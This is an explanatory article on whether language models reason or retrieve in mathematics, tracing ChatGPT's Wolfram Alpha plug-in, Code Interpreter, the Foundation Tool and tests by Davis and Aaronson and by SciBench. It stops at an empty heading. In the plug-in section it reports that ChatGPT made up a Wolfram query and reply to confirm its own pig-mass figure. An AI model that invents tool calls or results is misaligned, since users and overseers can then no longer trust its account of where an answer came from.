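# Reasoning or retrieval in the mathematics of language models, with and without tools such as Wolfram Alpha

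## What counts as reasoning and what counts as retrieval

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. People now use the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for mathematics ranging from school sums to open research problems. Researchers disagree about where the answers come from. A model may reproduce an answer to the same question, or a nearly identical one, from its training data, or it may work the answer out. Many systems can also pass the calculation to an outside program such as Wolfram Alpha, a website that computes answers to mathematical questions, in which case the model itself may do little of the work.

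The terms "reasoning" and "retrieval" are too imprecise for the choice people often pose between them. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, describe human reasoning broadly as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. Someone who remembers a formula and puts a number into it meets that description, as does someone who finds a new proof.

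### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Training starts with a very large body of text, most of it from the web, with code, books and academic papers added. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the network, also called weights) to make that token slightly more probable. The finished model contains only the parameters, not the text, but they encode some passages well enough for the model to reproduce them word for word. The training data end at a cutoff date, which was September 2024 for GPT-5, released in August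 2025.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. It then made specialist versions for mathematics, coding and other fields, first by further training on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

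A language model answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text before it runs again. Each run sends the text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation can go into each token. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that one pass can apply a fixed series of operations but struggles when the number of steps depends on intermediate results. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, eases this limit because each step becomes input for the next. A theorem shows that, in an idealised setting, a model that can write t(n) intermediate tokens for an input of length n can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer, completes in t(n) steps. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, mostly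 by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought.

A chain of thought does not reliably show where the answer came from. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reproduce a solution to a word problem about two daughters planting flowers. The written steps correctly reach 10 flowers in all and 10/2 = 5 for each daughter, but the final answer is 6.

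In some systems, the model can write a tool call, which is text that makes an outside program run. The program's output is then added to the text the model reads. The program may be a search engine, a Python interpreter or a computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas and numbers by fixed, exact rules. In other work, the model writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. A successful check shows that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the idea of the proof was new.

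### From a stored sum to a new theorem

The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 is 5,050. This answer appears in many books and web pages, usually next to a story about the young Gauss. A model can recall it by reproducing what training stored in its weights, without doing the addition.

A model is much less likely to have a stored answer for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 837, but it can still recall the formula n(n+1)/2 and calculate 837 × 838 / 2 = 350,703. In that case, it retrieves the formula from memory and computes the number. The model has used a learned procedure, a general method acquired in training and applied to a case outside the training data.

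A model without the formula could derive it by writing the sum from 1 to n on one line and the same sum backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two lines together make n(n + 1), and one line makes half of that. Derivation here means reaching a result by steps that were not available, as a whole, in the training data or from a tool. The pairing argument is as famous as the number 5,050, so a model that writes it out flawlessly may be reciting it. With a result this well known, no written answer can show that the model derived it. A theorem about sums that nobody had stated before would be better evidence, and would lie at the far end of the scale.

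The model can also send the sum to Wolfram Alpha, as ChatGPT could from 2023 through a plug-in. This falls outside the range from recall to derivation because the tool does the calculation. The model still has to turn the question into a request that the tool can execute, and then interpret the reply.

Nwadike and colleagues use slightly different categories: memorization (near-exact reproduction of text), comprehension (associations that survive rewording) and reasoning, which they define as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on intermediate results. By that definition, putting 837 into a known formula hardly counts as reasoning, since the order of operations is fixed beforehand, but searching for the pairing trick does. This strict definition would exclude much of what schools teach as mathematics. More usefully, they observe that a model trained on three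 word problems of some kind may have to search for the solution to a fourth, while one trained on ten thousand may need only pattern completion for the next. Which category a problem falls into therefore depends on the model's training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for most commercial models.

In the extreme case, called contamination, the training data contains the test questions or their answers. The same questions can then test recall instead of derivation.

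A single answer can mix retrieval and reasoning, much as a student's would. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences in chains of thought by function. The categories include recalling facts and definitions, starting a concrete calculation, and checking a result just obtained, and all three can appear in the same solution.

### Recall and lookup

"Retrieval" covers two very different processes. In recall, the model produces the answer from its own weights. In lookup, the system fetches the answer from an outside source while responding, for instance by searching the web. Unlike recall, lookup leaves its query and reply in the session record, and an experimenter can switch it off. Lookup can also reach facts later than the training cutoff.

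A tool call need not be a lookup either. Wolfram Alpha fetches the population of France from stored data, but it computes the sum from 1 to 837 by rule. A system may also look up a method. The system in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) stores procedures taken from earlier solutions and fetches relevant ones while the model works on a new problem, but the model still has to carry them out. The system improved several openly available reasoning models in mathematics, science and coding.

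Tools also introduce new kinds of error. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short Python script, did far better than the models without code execution. Its remaining errors were interface failures, in which the model skipped the tool or miscopied its correct answer.

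### Why stored answers cannot be enough

Counting alone rules out pure recall for the multiplication of eight-digit numbers. The first digit can be any of nine and each of the other seven any of ten, so there are 9 × 10⁷ such numbers and (9 × 10⁷)² = 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs to multiply. DeepSeek's corpus of 33 trillion tokens has one token for every 245 pairs. Even if every token held a different pair and its product, the corpus would cover only 0.4% of the pairs, or 0.8% if pairs that differ only in order are counted once.

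Larger corpora are still too small to cover every pair. The biggest entry in a table of training sets kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, is 1.5 × 10¹⁴ datapoints, which leaves 54 pairs for every datapoint. The model also has too little storage. V4-Pro has one parameter for about 5,000 pairs, and a product of this size takes around 50 bits to write down. A full table would therefore need more than 100,000 bits per parameter even after the halving, whereas DeepSeek stores many of those parameters in four bits each.

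The argument applies only where a model multiplies such numbers reliably and without a tool. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, told AIhub that two earlier models struggled to do this, GPT-4o with four-digit numbers and its successor o1 beyond nine digits. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got 20 out of 20 products right at every length tested from 2 to 20 digits. The open model gpt-oss-120b matched this up to 10 digits, but got only 16 right at 15 digits and 3 at 20. Twenty problems are enough to be informative, because a model that had stored the answers to half of all pairs and could do nothing else would get twenty random ones right about once in a million tries.

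The problems have to be random. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, gave dozens of models the same seven multiplication problems, and by June 2026 three models had answered every one correctly on all five attempts. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Such a neat product may well appear on web pages, so the correct answers could come from recall.

A network can be very small if it learns a rule instead of a table of answers. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a 321-parameter network, not a language model, that learned from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error. Storing unrelated answers is much harder for a network than learning a rule. In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), a model trained on random results in place of the true ones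 needed 1,000 passes over the training data to reproduce 87.8% of them, far more than it needed to learn real addition and multiplication.

Models' errors also suggest that they follow a procedure. Bie and colleagues found that two mistakes familiar from school arithmetic, misaligning columns and carrying wrongly, accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The carrying errors appeared to be independent, so if each risky carry fails with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication, accuracy also fell as the number of carries rose, which looking up stored products would not readily explain.

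None of this shows that the model derived anything. Long multiplication is in every school curriculum, and a model can recall the procedure just as it recalls 5,050. *Sketchpad* presents an extreme example, a small model that reads images as well as text and does long multiplication with five tables that have 1,553 entries in total. One table takes two digits and a carry and returns a digit and a new carry. Every step is a stored fact, yet the system can compute more products than any table could hold. Whether to call that reasoning depends partly on what the word means, and what it implies for intelligence is a separate question. Counting rules out only the possibility that the model stores an answer to each question.

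### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can learn more by making a controlled change to a known problem, called a perturbation, and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model relying on memory should tend to give the old answer after an edit that alters the meaning, while a rewording that keeps the meaning may throw it off. A model that reasons should change its answer after the first kind of edit and keep it after the second.

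Errors that look like retrieval can have other causes. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, showed models examples of the new rules and counted how often they still gave the ordinary answer. Weaker models often did, even after many examples, and the study attributes this to memorized knowledge. But a model that still ran the ordinary addition procedure would give the same wrong answer as one that recalled the sum.

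Rare types of problem raise a similar difficulty. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, where the method is familiar but practice material is scarce. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. They measured pass@32, the chance that at least one of the 32 attempts is correct. The models solved every base-10 addition problem in at least one attempt. In base-7 multiplication, the worst of the four combinations, an average of 40% of problems stayed unsolved. Either poor recall or too little practice with the procedure would produce such a gap.

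Looking inside the network could provide more direct evidence. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity can separate prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for a fact. This direction distinguishes types of question, but a researcher has to trace the model's calculation to learn how it reached a particular answer.

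| What changes | Recall | Learned procedure | Tool or lookup | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers in a known problem | The old answer, or a wrong one | Correct, with more slips as the numbers grow | Correct if the model puts the request properly | Correct, apart from slips in calculation |
| The problem is new | Failure | Success only if a known method fits | Lookup finds nothing; computation helps once the model has set the problem up | Success is possible |
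| The type was rare in training | Failure | Lower accuracy | The tool computes as well as before; more interface failures | A smaller loss than for a learned procedure |
| The experimenter removes the tool | No change | No change | Accuracy drops to what the model can do alone | No change |
| Researchers inspect the network | A direct path from question to answer | Intermediate results, such as carries | Activity that prepares the request and copies the reply | Intermediate results in a combination absent from training |

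## How ChatGPT worked with the Wolfram plug-in, and what replaced it

ChatGPT had no calculator when OpenAI released it in November 2022, so the network generated every digit in its answers, one token at a time. In January 2023, Stephen Wolfram published a set of ChatGPT's errors in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT* and proposed connecting it to Wolfram Alpha, which his company makes. The post was partly an advertisement, but the errors are still instructive because they have different causes.

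### ChatGPT's errors without a tool

Wolfram asked how far it is from Chicago to Tokyo, and ChatGPT gave a wrong figure in a convincing paragraph. If the training data had contained this distance, Wolfram argued, the model could have repeated it. Otherwise it needed an algorithm, and examples of distances between other cities were not enough to supply one. For a spherical Earth the algorithm is short. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the latitudes of the two cities and Δλ the difference between their longitudes. The angle σ between the cities, seen from the centre of the Earth, satisfies

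cos σ = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ

and the distance is σ, in radians, times the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. Chicago is at 41.9° N, 87.6° W and Tokyo at 35.7° N, 139.7° E, so σ is about 1.59 and the distance about 10,100 km.

ChatGPT also got the integral of x² cos 2x wrong. Integrating by parts twice gives

∫ x² cos 2x dx = (x²/2 − 1/4) sin 2x + (x/2) cos 2x + C.

ChatGPT's answer looked plausible. When Wolfram asked it to show its working, its explanation contained the sort of mistakes a confused student makes. Wolfram did not take the explanation as a record of how the model had reached its answer.

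ChatGPT failed on other questions for different reasons. It could not compute 3⁷³, a 35-digit number, though a calculator would have helped. It seemed to have the right areas for the countries of Central America but ranked them incorrectly. It also invented livestock numbers for Turkey and cited a relevant source for them, an error that a calculator would not have prevented.

To correct the distance, Wolfram manually put the question to Wolfram Alpha, pasted the reply into the conversation and asked ChatGPT again. ChatGPT then gave the right figure, which it only had to copy from the reply.

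### A question's route through the plug-in

OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, and on the same day Wolfram launched one that did this pasting automatically. Wolfram's *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* describes two entry points. One accepted plain English, even if loosely worded. Wolfram Alpha translated it into the Wolfram Language, the programming language underneath Wolfram Alpha, and ran the result. The other accepted Wolfram Language code directly, which allowed longer and more elaborate calculations but required the model to write the code exactly right.

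The model first read the plug-in's instructions. It then read the user's question and wrote either an answer or a request that named an entry point and contained the query or code. ChatGPT sent the request to Wolfram's servers. The reply became part of the text that the model read, and the model continued writing from there, sometimes with another request.

ChatGPT determined when to call the plug-in, and neither Wolfram nor the user controlled this. OpenAI had trained it to use outside tools, and the instructions described the kinds of question that suited the plug-in. In one session it guessed that a string of letters was DNA and called the plug-in only after the user typed "Use Wolfram". The model could also depart from explicit instructions. Wolfram's staff warned in *Q&A from April 17, 2023* that if a user dictated a question about the population of France, the model might send "france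 population" instead.

Wolfram's team instructed the model to prefer plain English unless it needed to run code, according to a copy of the instructions on a third-party site, *Wolfram ChatGPT Plugin*. The model had to break up problems with several steps, turn the steps into equations with single-letter variables, and send those. It had to drop counting units such as books and dogs but could keep real units such as kilograms. The instructions for Wolfram Alpha's simpler plug-in, which accepted only plain English, contain the same rule about word problems. The rule left the model to work out which equations to solve, the part of a word problem that schoolchildren find hard.

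Other instructions were meant to stop the model from making things up. It had to look up the Wolfram Language's internal names for animals or countries with a function that finds the official name, rather than invent them, and tell the user about any information that did not come from Wolfram. The team wrote its ban on underscores in variable names in capital letters, but ChatGPT still sometimes used them. Stephen Wolfram compared writing such instructions to animal wrangling.

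For a plain-English query, Wolfram Alpha returned text in a format made for language models, often with more facts than the question required, and the model selected what to use. The text could include alternative interpretations of the query, which helped the model send a second query when a question about the size of Mercury first returned a result for the wrong Mercury. For code, the plug-in returned the code's output, which could be a number, a formula, a graphic or an error.

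After a failed call, the model could shorten the query, switch to the other entry point, or correct the code and run it again. According to Wolfram's staff, it sometimes answered without the tool instead. A correct answer from ChatGPT with the plug-in switched on could therefore have come from the model alone.

ChatGPT could also fabricate an exchange with the tool. One participant in the April session had no access to the plug-in but asked ChatGPT to use Wolfram to estimate the total mass of pigs in the Netherlands. It multiplied 12.4 million pigs by 100 kg, then made up a query to Wolfram Alpha and a reply confirming the answer of 1.24 billion kg. The staff advised looking for the grey boxes that ChatGPT displayed when it made a real call. A user could open the box and read both the request and the reply, which are much better evidence of where a number came from than the model's own account.

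### Computed answers and stored data

Many replies from Wolfram Alpha combined lookup with computation. It calculated the distance between Chicago and Tokyo from the cities' coordinates, which it looked up in its database. It used an astronomical prediction for the current distance to Jupiter and a live feed for the temperatures in Timbuktu and New York, with one call for each city.

Sometimes the model had to carry data from one entry point to the other. To draw a map of beef production, ChatGPT got the figures from Wolfram Alpha and then wrote Wolfram Language code that included them as plain numbers. Stephen Wolfram thought it was a slight pity that the code no longer contained the original query. The model could also have miscopied a number, and the tool would then have drawn the wrong map without reporting an error.

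Stored data can be out of date, unlike a computed value such as 3⁷³. In Wolfram's *Q&A from April 18, 2023*, a user asked why much of Wolfram Alpha's economic data ended in 2020 or 2021. The staff replied that they preferred sources covering all countries in the same way, and that such data were often a year or two old. The user then complained about a 2007 estimate for the population of Madrid. When ChatGPT repeated a figure of this kind, it was looking it up in a better-maintained database instead of recalling it from its weights. Wolfram Alpha could also compute results that no one had ever stored, so a correct answer to a new calculation is not evidence that the model reasoned its way to it.

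### Four jobs in one answer

Answering a mathematical question involves understanding it, choosing a method, computing the result and checking it. With the plug-in, the model always had to interpret the question, and Wolfram's software did any computing the model sent to it. Either the model or the software could choose the method.

For the integral of x² cos 2x, the model only had to copy the expression into a request. The Wolfram Language chose how to integrate it, and the model did not need to know about integration by parts. Wolfram's instructions gave another example, the time needed to pay off $9,000 on a credit card at 23% a year with $300 a month. The model was to reduce this to "credit card balance $9000, apr %23, $300/month", and Wolfram Alpha supplied the formula. For a debt B, a monthly payment p and a monthly interest rate r, the number of payments is

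n = −ln(1 − rB/p) / ln(1 + r).

With r = 0.23/12 this gives 45.07, or 45 full payments and a small final one. The model had done little beyond finding three numbers in a sentence. It has to do much more when a word problem fits no ready-made formula.

GPT-4 did not always pass computations to the plug-in. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, examined every request and reply in their tests on 105 original problems. When a problem required sorting a list by mass or date, GPT-4 always did the sorting itself, sometimes incorrectly. It also did a fair amount of decimal arithmetic unaided, mostly correctly. Some of its calls were pointless. In one, it sent Wolfram the formula F = m*a, asked for F, and received "a m".

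ChatGPT still had to do most of the checking. The tool could report that code would not run, but it could not check whether the code answered the user's question. In one of Wolfram's examples, ChatGPT rejected a solution because the number of turkeys could not be negative. Davis and Aaronson found that GPT-4 sometimes flagged a nonsensical result but had little ability to find the cause. In *Q&A from April 19, 2023*, Wolfram's staff recommended asking ChatGPT to write test cases for its code and revise the code until they all passed. This catches programming errors, but a misreading of the question is harder to catch because the model may base the tests on the same misreading.

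### The bank accounts

One of Davis and Aaronson's problems separates the four jobs well. Joe and Jim each open a bank account on 1 January 2000, Joe with $1,000 and Jim with $900. Joe's account pays 5% interest every 31 December, and he adds $500 every 1 January. Jim's account pays 10% every 31 December, and he adds nothing. When will Jim have more money than Joe?

The dates need some care. Joe's opening $1,000 takes the place of a deposit in 2000, so he first adds $500 on 1 January 2001, the day after the first interest payment. Let Aₙ be Joe's balance and Bₙ Jim's just after the nth interest payment, on 31 December of the year 1999 + n. Then

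A₁ = 1,050 and Aₙ₊₁ = 1.05 × (Aₙ + 500)

B₁ = 990 and Bₙ₊₁ = 1.1 × Bₙ.

The question is now which n first makes Bₙ larger than Aₙ. A short Python loop can find it:

```
joe, jim, year = 1000, 900, 2000
while True:
    joe = joe * 1.05
    jim = jim * 1.10
    if jim > joe:
        break
    joe = joe + 500
    year = year + 1
print(year)
```

The loop prints 2052. The balances around that date, rounded to the cent, are:

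| After interest on | Joe | Jim |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2000 | $1,050.00 | $990.00 |
| 31 December 2051 | $128,570.89 | $127,838.64 |
| 31 December 2052 | $135,524.44 | $140,622.50 |

Jim is $732.25 behind at the end of 2051 and $5,098.06 ahead a year later. Davis and Aaronson give the answer as 2053, "more precisely, December 31, 2052". They give two dates because their own loop compares the accounts on 1 January, after Joe's deposit. Joe then has $136,024.44, still less than Jim. If Jim's lead had been under $500, Joe's deposit would have put Joe back in front overnight, and checking only on 1 January would have missed Jim's lead.

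The recurrences have the solutions Aₙ = 11,000 × 1.05ⁿ − 10,500 and Bₙ = 900 × 1.1ⁿ, but no simple algebraic rearrangement of Bₙ > Aₙ isolates n. Dropping the 10,500 as small beside the other terms and taking logarithms gives n > 53.8, so 54 payments, which is one year too late.

| Job | What it involves here | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Seeing that only Joe makes deposits, and that they follow the interest by a day | The model |
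| Choosing a method | Stepping through the years until Jim is ahead | The model |
| Computing | 53 rounds of interest on two accounts | The tool, if the model sends it the loop |
| Checking | Looking at the year before, and at both sides of Joe's deposit | The model, which can ask the tool for the balances |

GPT-4 with the Wolfram plug-in wrote a loop, while GPT-4 with a Python tool tried to work through the years without running any code and got the answer wrong. The problem was new, so GPT-4 could hardly have recalled the date. But a loop for compound interest is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so writing one for Joe and Jim is a good example of applying a learned procedure to a new case. The arithmetic was flawless, but the tool did it, so it isn't further evidence about the model.

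### Before and after the plug-in

Researchers had divided the work in this way before Wolfram did. In November 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models, which write the solution to a word problem as a Python program that a Python interpreter then runs. The researchers put a few worked examples before the question, and the model continued in the same style without being retrained.

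Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta presented in February 2023, learned to use tools through training. The researchers had a model insert calls to a calculator, a Wikipedia search and other tools into ordinary text. They ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier for the model to predict. Then they trained the model further on the text with those calls included. This taught it where a call tends to help, and people had to supply only a handful of examples for each tool.

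On 6 July 2023 OpenAI announced Code Interpreter, a general-purpose rival to the Wolfram plug-in that let GPT-4 write and run Python. Davis and Aaronson had nearly finished their first two sets of tests with Wolfram when they heard of it three days later, and they ran all the problems again. Python has extensive mathematical libraries, including one for algebra, though it lacks Wolfram's curated data.

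OpenAI stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024 (Davis, 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*). By that autumn, GPT-4 could write and run Python as part of its normal service. Wolfram's company replaced its plug-in with Wolfram GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT.

### Tool use in 2026

The plug-in depended heavily on written instructions, but developers now also train models to use tools. When OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach them how and when to use tools. In this kind of training, the model may run code or search the web while attempting a problem, and the training makes both correct answers and the tool calls that led to them more likely.

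If the reward depends only on the final answer, skipping a tool does not reduce it as long as the model gets the answer right unaided. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Bie and colleagues observed, sometimes added long numbers itself when it could have run Python. With current models, as with the plug-in, a tool's availability does not establish that the model used it.

The case for a mathematical tool has also changed. In March 2023 Wolfram wrote that a language model could not be expected to do "actual nontrivial computations" by itself. *Sketchpad* reports tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly without help, so the claim no longer holds for calculations of that size. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, Wolfram now bases the case on "deep computation" and precise knowledge. This is easier to defend, because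 a model that can multiply long numbers may still be a poor choice for a calculation with a million steps, and it still needs an outside source for current data such as today's temperature in Timbuktu.

Wolfram announced the Foundation Tool, its current product for language models, in a post on 23 February 2026. Wolfram calls the underlying method computation-augmented generation, by analogy with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages from existing documents and adds them to the model's input. The Foundation Tool adds newly computed results as well. There are three ways to use it. The simplest is a service based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. Developers can also rent Agent One, which combines a language model with Wolfram's software, or build individual components into their own systems.

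The MCP version resembles the 2023 plug-in. It gives the model three tools: WolframAlpha for questions in ordinary language, WolframLanguageEvaluator for code, and WolframContext, which searches Wolfram's documentation and other resources. The search tool is new, and a model can use it to look up the name of a function it fails to recall. Users can add Wolfram to ChatGPT as an app and to Claude as a connector. For Claude, Wolfram recommends letting the question and search tools run without approval but requiring the user's approval before any code runs. The cloud version treats every request separately, whereas a version on the user's own computer can keep data between steps, which suits longer calculations.

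On its product page, Wolfram promises computed results free of hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. This promise can cover only the tool's part of the work. In 2023 Wolfram's staff told users that ChatGPT would still do its own reasoning around the plug-in's results and could hallucinate in doing so. For example, if a model misreads Joe's deposits, the tool will still return a precise answer, but to the wrong problem.

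The division of labour has also become harder to see from outside. According to the product page, the Foundation Tool can write the Wolfram Language code for a request as well as run it, so a user or a model may no longer need to know the language. In Agent One, a single service takes the question and returns the answer. The company says each answer comes with the code that produced it. A reader can use that code to rerun the calculation and see which method the system chose, but cannot tell from it whether the language model worked out the method or repeated one that appeared often in its training data.

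## Tests of models with and without mathematical tools

Testing a model on the same problems with and without a tool shows directly what the tool contributes. If the score drops without the tool, the model needed the tool to solve some of them. If the model fails a problem either way, it lacks something the tool cannot supply, such as a correct reading of the question.

In the most detailed study of the Wolfram plug-in, done in the summer of 2023, Davis and Aaronson compared two tools with each other and hardly tested GPT-4 alone. But they went through all the output by hand and published it with comments, so a reader can often see exactly where a wrong answer came from.

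### The 105 problems of 2023

The computer scientists Ernest Davis, of New York University, and Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, tested GPT-4 with maths plugins. Davis was sceptical of OpenAI's claims, while Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI and excited about the technology. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson called the study an "adversarial collaboration". The two wrote their own problems, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored the answers, except for a handful that a web search would find, but it could still recall the formulas.

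Davis wrote 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems, which combine fairly elementary science with tedious calculation. One is to find the gravitational force between two hollow metal spheres. Davis also wrote 53 "Calculation-Free" problems that a person with a map or an encyclopedia could answer without pencil and paper, such as what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. Aaronson's 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems have more interesting answers, such as the probability that a random 100 × 100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible in arithmetic modulo 2 (about 0.289).

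| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical (32) | 8.25 | 10 | – |
| Calculation-Free (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Motivated Numerical (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 | – |

Correcting for guessing makes GPT-4's respectable raw scores on the Calculation-Free problems look much weaker. On a scale where random guessing earns 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-4 scored 27% with Wolfram Alpha and 38% with Code Interpreter. Twelve of these problems asked whether three cities, taken in order, run clockwise or counterclockwise. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha for all twelve and got five right, while random guessing would average six.

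GPT-4 did worst on the Arbitrary Numerical problems, where the tools should have helped most. Davis and Aaronson marked 23 of the 32 answers obtained with Wolfram Alpha as completely wrong. They attributed 16 of those to a misunderstood problem or a wrong analysis, which correct arithmetic would not have fixed. They admit that such labels are "reckless anthropomorphism" and mean them only as a rough guide.

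Davis and Aaronson (2024) give a good example in their annotated outputs, *“Arbitrary Numerical” Science Problems*. Someone pours 200 cm³ of water into a cylinder 8 cm across and then sets a 4 cm cube of rock on the bottom, and the task is to find the height of the water. The rock is fully submerged, so water and rock together fill 264 cm³, and the height is 264/16π = 5.25 cm. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 subtracted the rock's volume from the water's instead of adding it and answered 2.72 cm. This is impossible because the water was already almost 4 cm high, and adding a rock can't lower it.

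GPT-4 with Code Interpreter got 5.25 cm. Python offers no more help than Wolfram Alpha with the physics of submerged rocks, so the difference probably lies in how the model happened to set up the problem each time. Davis and Aaronson mostly ran each problem once with each tool, so some of the gap between the two columns of scores must be luck. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck. Davis and Aaronson's project page describes a test by Tanuj Kumar and Mikhail Kats, who gave GPT-4 with Code Interpreter 13 first-year problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism, ten times each. The most frequent answer was right for all 13.

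### Interface failures

GPT-4 sometimes failed to get the information it needed from the tool. For one sorting problem it queried Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, never got a usable reply and stopped without answering. With Code Interpreter available, it sorted the same list from memory without calling any tool and scored 0.96 out of 1. Wolfram Alpha made the result worse here because GPT-4 tried to look up a date it could have recalled.

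Another problem was to find the distance between two stars in astronomical units. GPT-4 set up the right equation and got the correct distance from Wolfram Alpha, 9.29 × 10¹¹ metres. Dividing this by 1.496 × 10¹¹ gives 6.21 astronomical units, but GPT-4 made eight calls without completing the conversion. In the matrix problem, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits in the numerator and denominator, and GPT-4 did not query it for a decimal instead.

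Some failures came from the Wolfram Language's reserved names. GPT-4 used E for energy in an integral, and the call failed because E already has a meaning in that language. In a problem about a school's band, chess club and drama society, GPT-4 called the groups B, C and D, and seven calls in a row failed, apparently because of the variable names.

The school problem also shows how an interface failure can hide a different mistake. Of 100 students, 60 are in the band, 48 in chess and 55 in drama. The overlaps are 18 for band and chess, 28 for band and drama, and 31 for chess and drama, with 8 students in all three. The task is to find the probability that a student in exactly one of chess and drama is not in the band. There are 48 + 55 − 2 × 31 = 41 such students, and 11 of them are not in the band, so the answer is 11/41, or 0.268. GPT-4's formulas wrongly added the 8 students in all three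 groups. Wolfram Alpha did not accept the request and so gave no answer, but if it had accepted, it would have returned the incorrect answer 29/49, or 0.59.

Other calls ran successfully but were useless, like the request for F = m*a described earlier. In one, GPT-4 entered the weights of all the gold and uranium ever mined into Python and had it return the same two numbers.

GPT-4 could also fail by not calling the tool, as it did with Code Interpreter on the bank-account problem. It worked through the balances in text and did every multiplication correctly, but it credited Joe with a single $500 deposit, left out his interest for the first year, and stopped in 2005 because it wrongly treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26.

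### How much the tools added

Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 significantly stronger, but acknowledged that they had no experimental evidence of this. They also called the absolute scores meaningless, since a different choice of problems would have changed them.

The few runs of GPT-4 alone show that the tools helped with calculation. For the two metal spheres, GPT-4 alone used the right formulas but got a force about 8,000 times too small. In a problem about chlorine in a triangular prism, the correct volume was √96 × 8 = 78.4 cm³, but GPT-4 moved the 8 under the root without squaring it and got 27.7. With either plug-in, it solved both problems. This agrees with Marcus's report in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think* that the plug-ins made straightforward calculations reliable, including products of eight-digit numbers and definite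 integrals, but not word problems that mix simple mathematics with simple science.

Measuring the average gain requires running the same models with and without the tool on many problems. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *SciBench* with problems from ten college textbooks in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In the comparison below, the researchers gave each model a few solved examples. The model then either wrote out its solution in words or turned it into a Python program, which the researchers ran.

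| Model | Solution in words | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12.0% | 19.9% |
| Claude 2 | 15.3% | 14.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.4% | 5.1% |

Python raised the scores of two of the seven models and lowered those of the other five, including two small open models not shown in the table. GPT-4's gain is smaller when measured against the 33.8% it scored with no examples and no tool. GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, scored 42.4% without a tool when prompted to think step by step, almost as high as GPT-4 with Python.

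The Wolfram Language lowered scores further. Compared with solutions in words, Claude 2 lost 6.7 percentage points and LLaMA-2-70B lost 6.2 of its 8.4. The models often could not write the language well enough to benefit from it. Most attempts to translate a solution into it ended in syntax errors, often because a model had used a reserved letter such as E or put an underscore in a variable name. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with Wolfram, and they used their own prompts instead of the plug-in. ChatGPT could read an error message and try again, so these results probably understate what the plug-in achieved.

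### The same problems a year later

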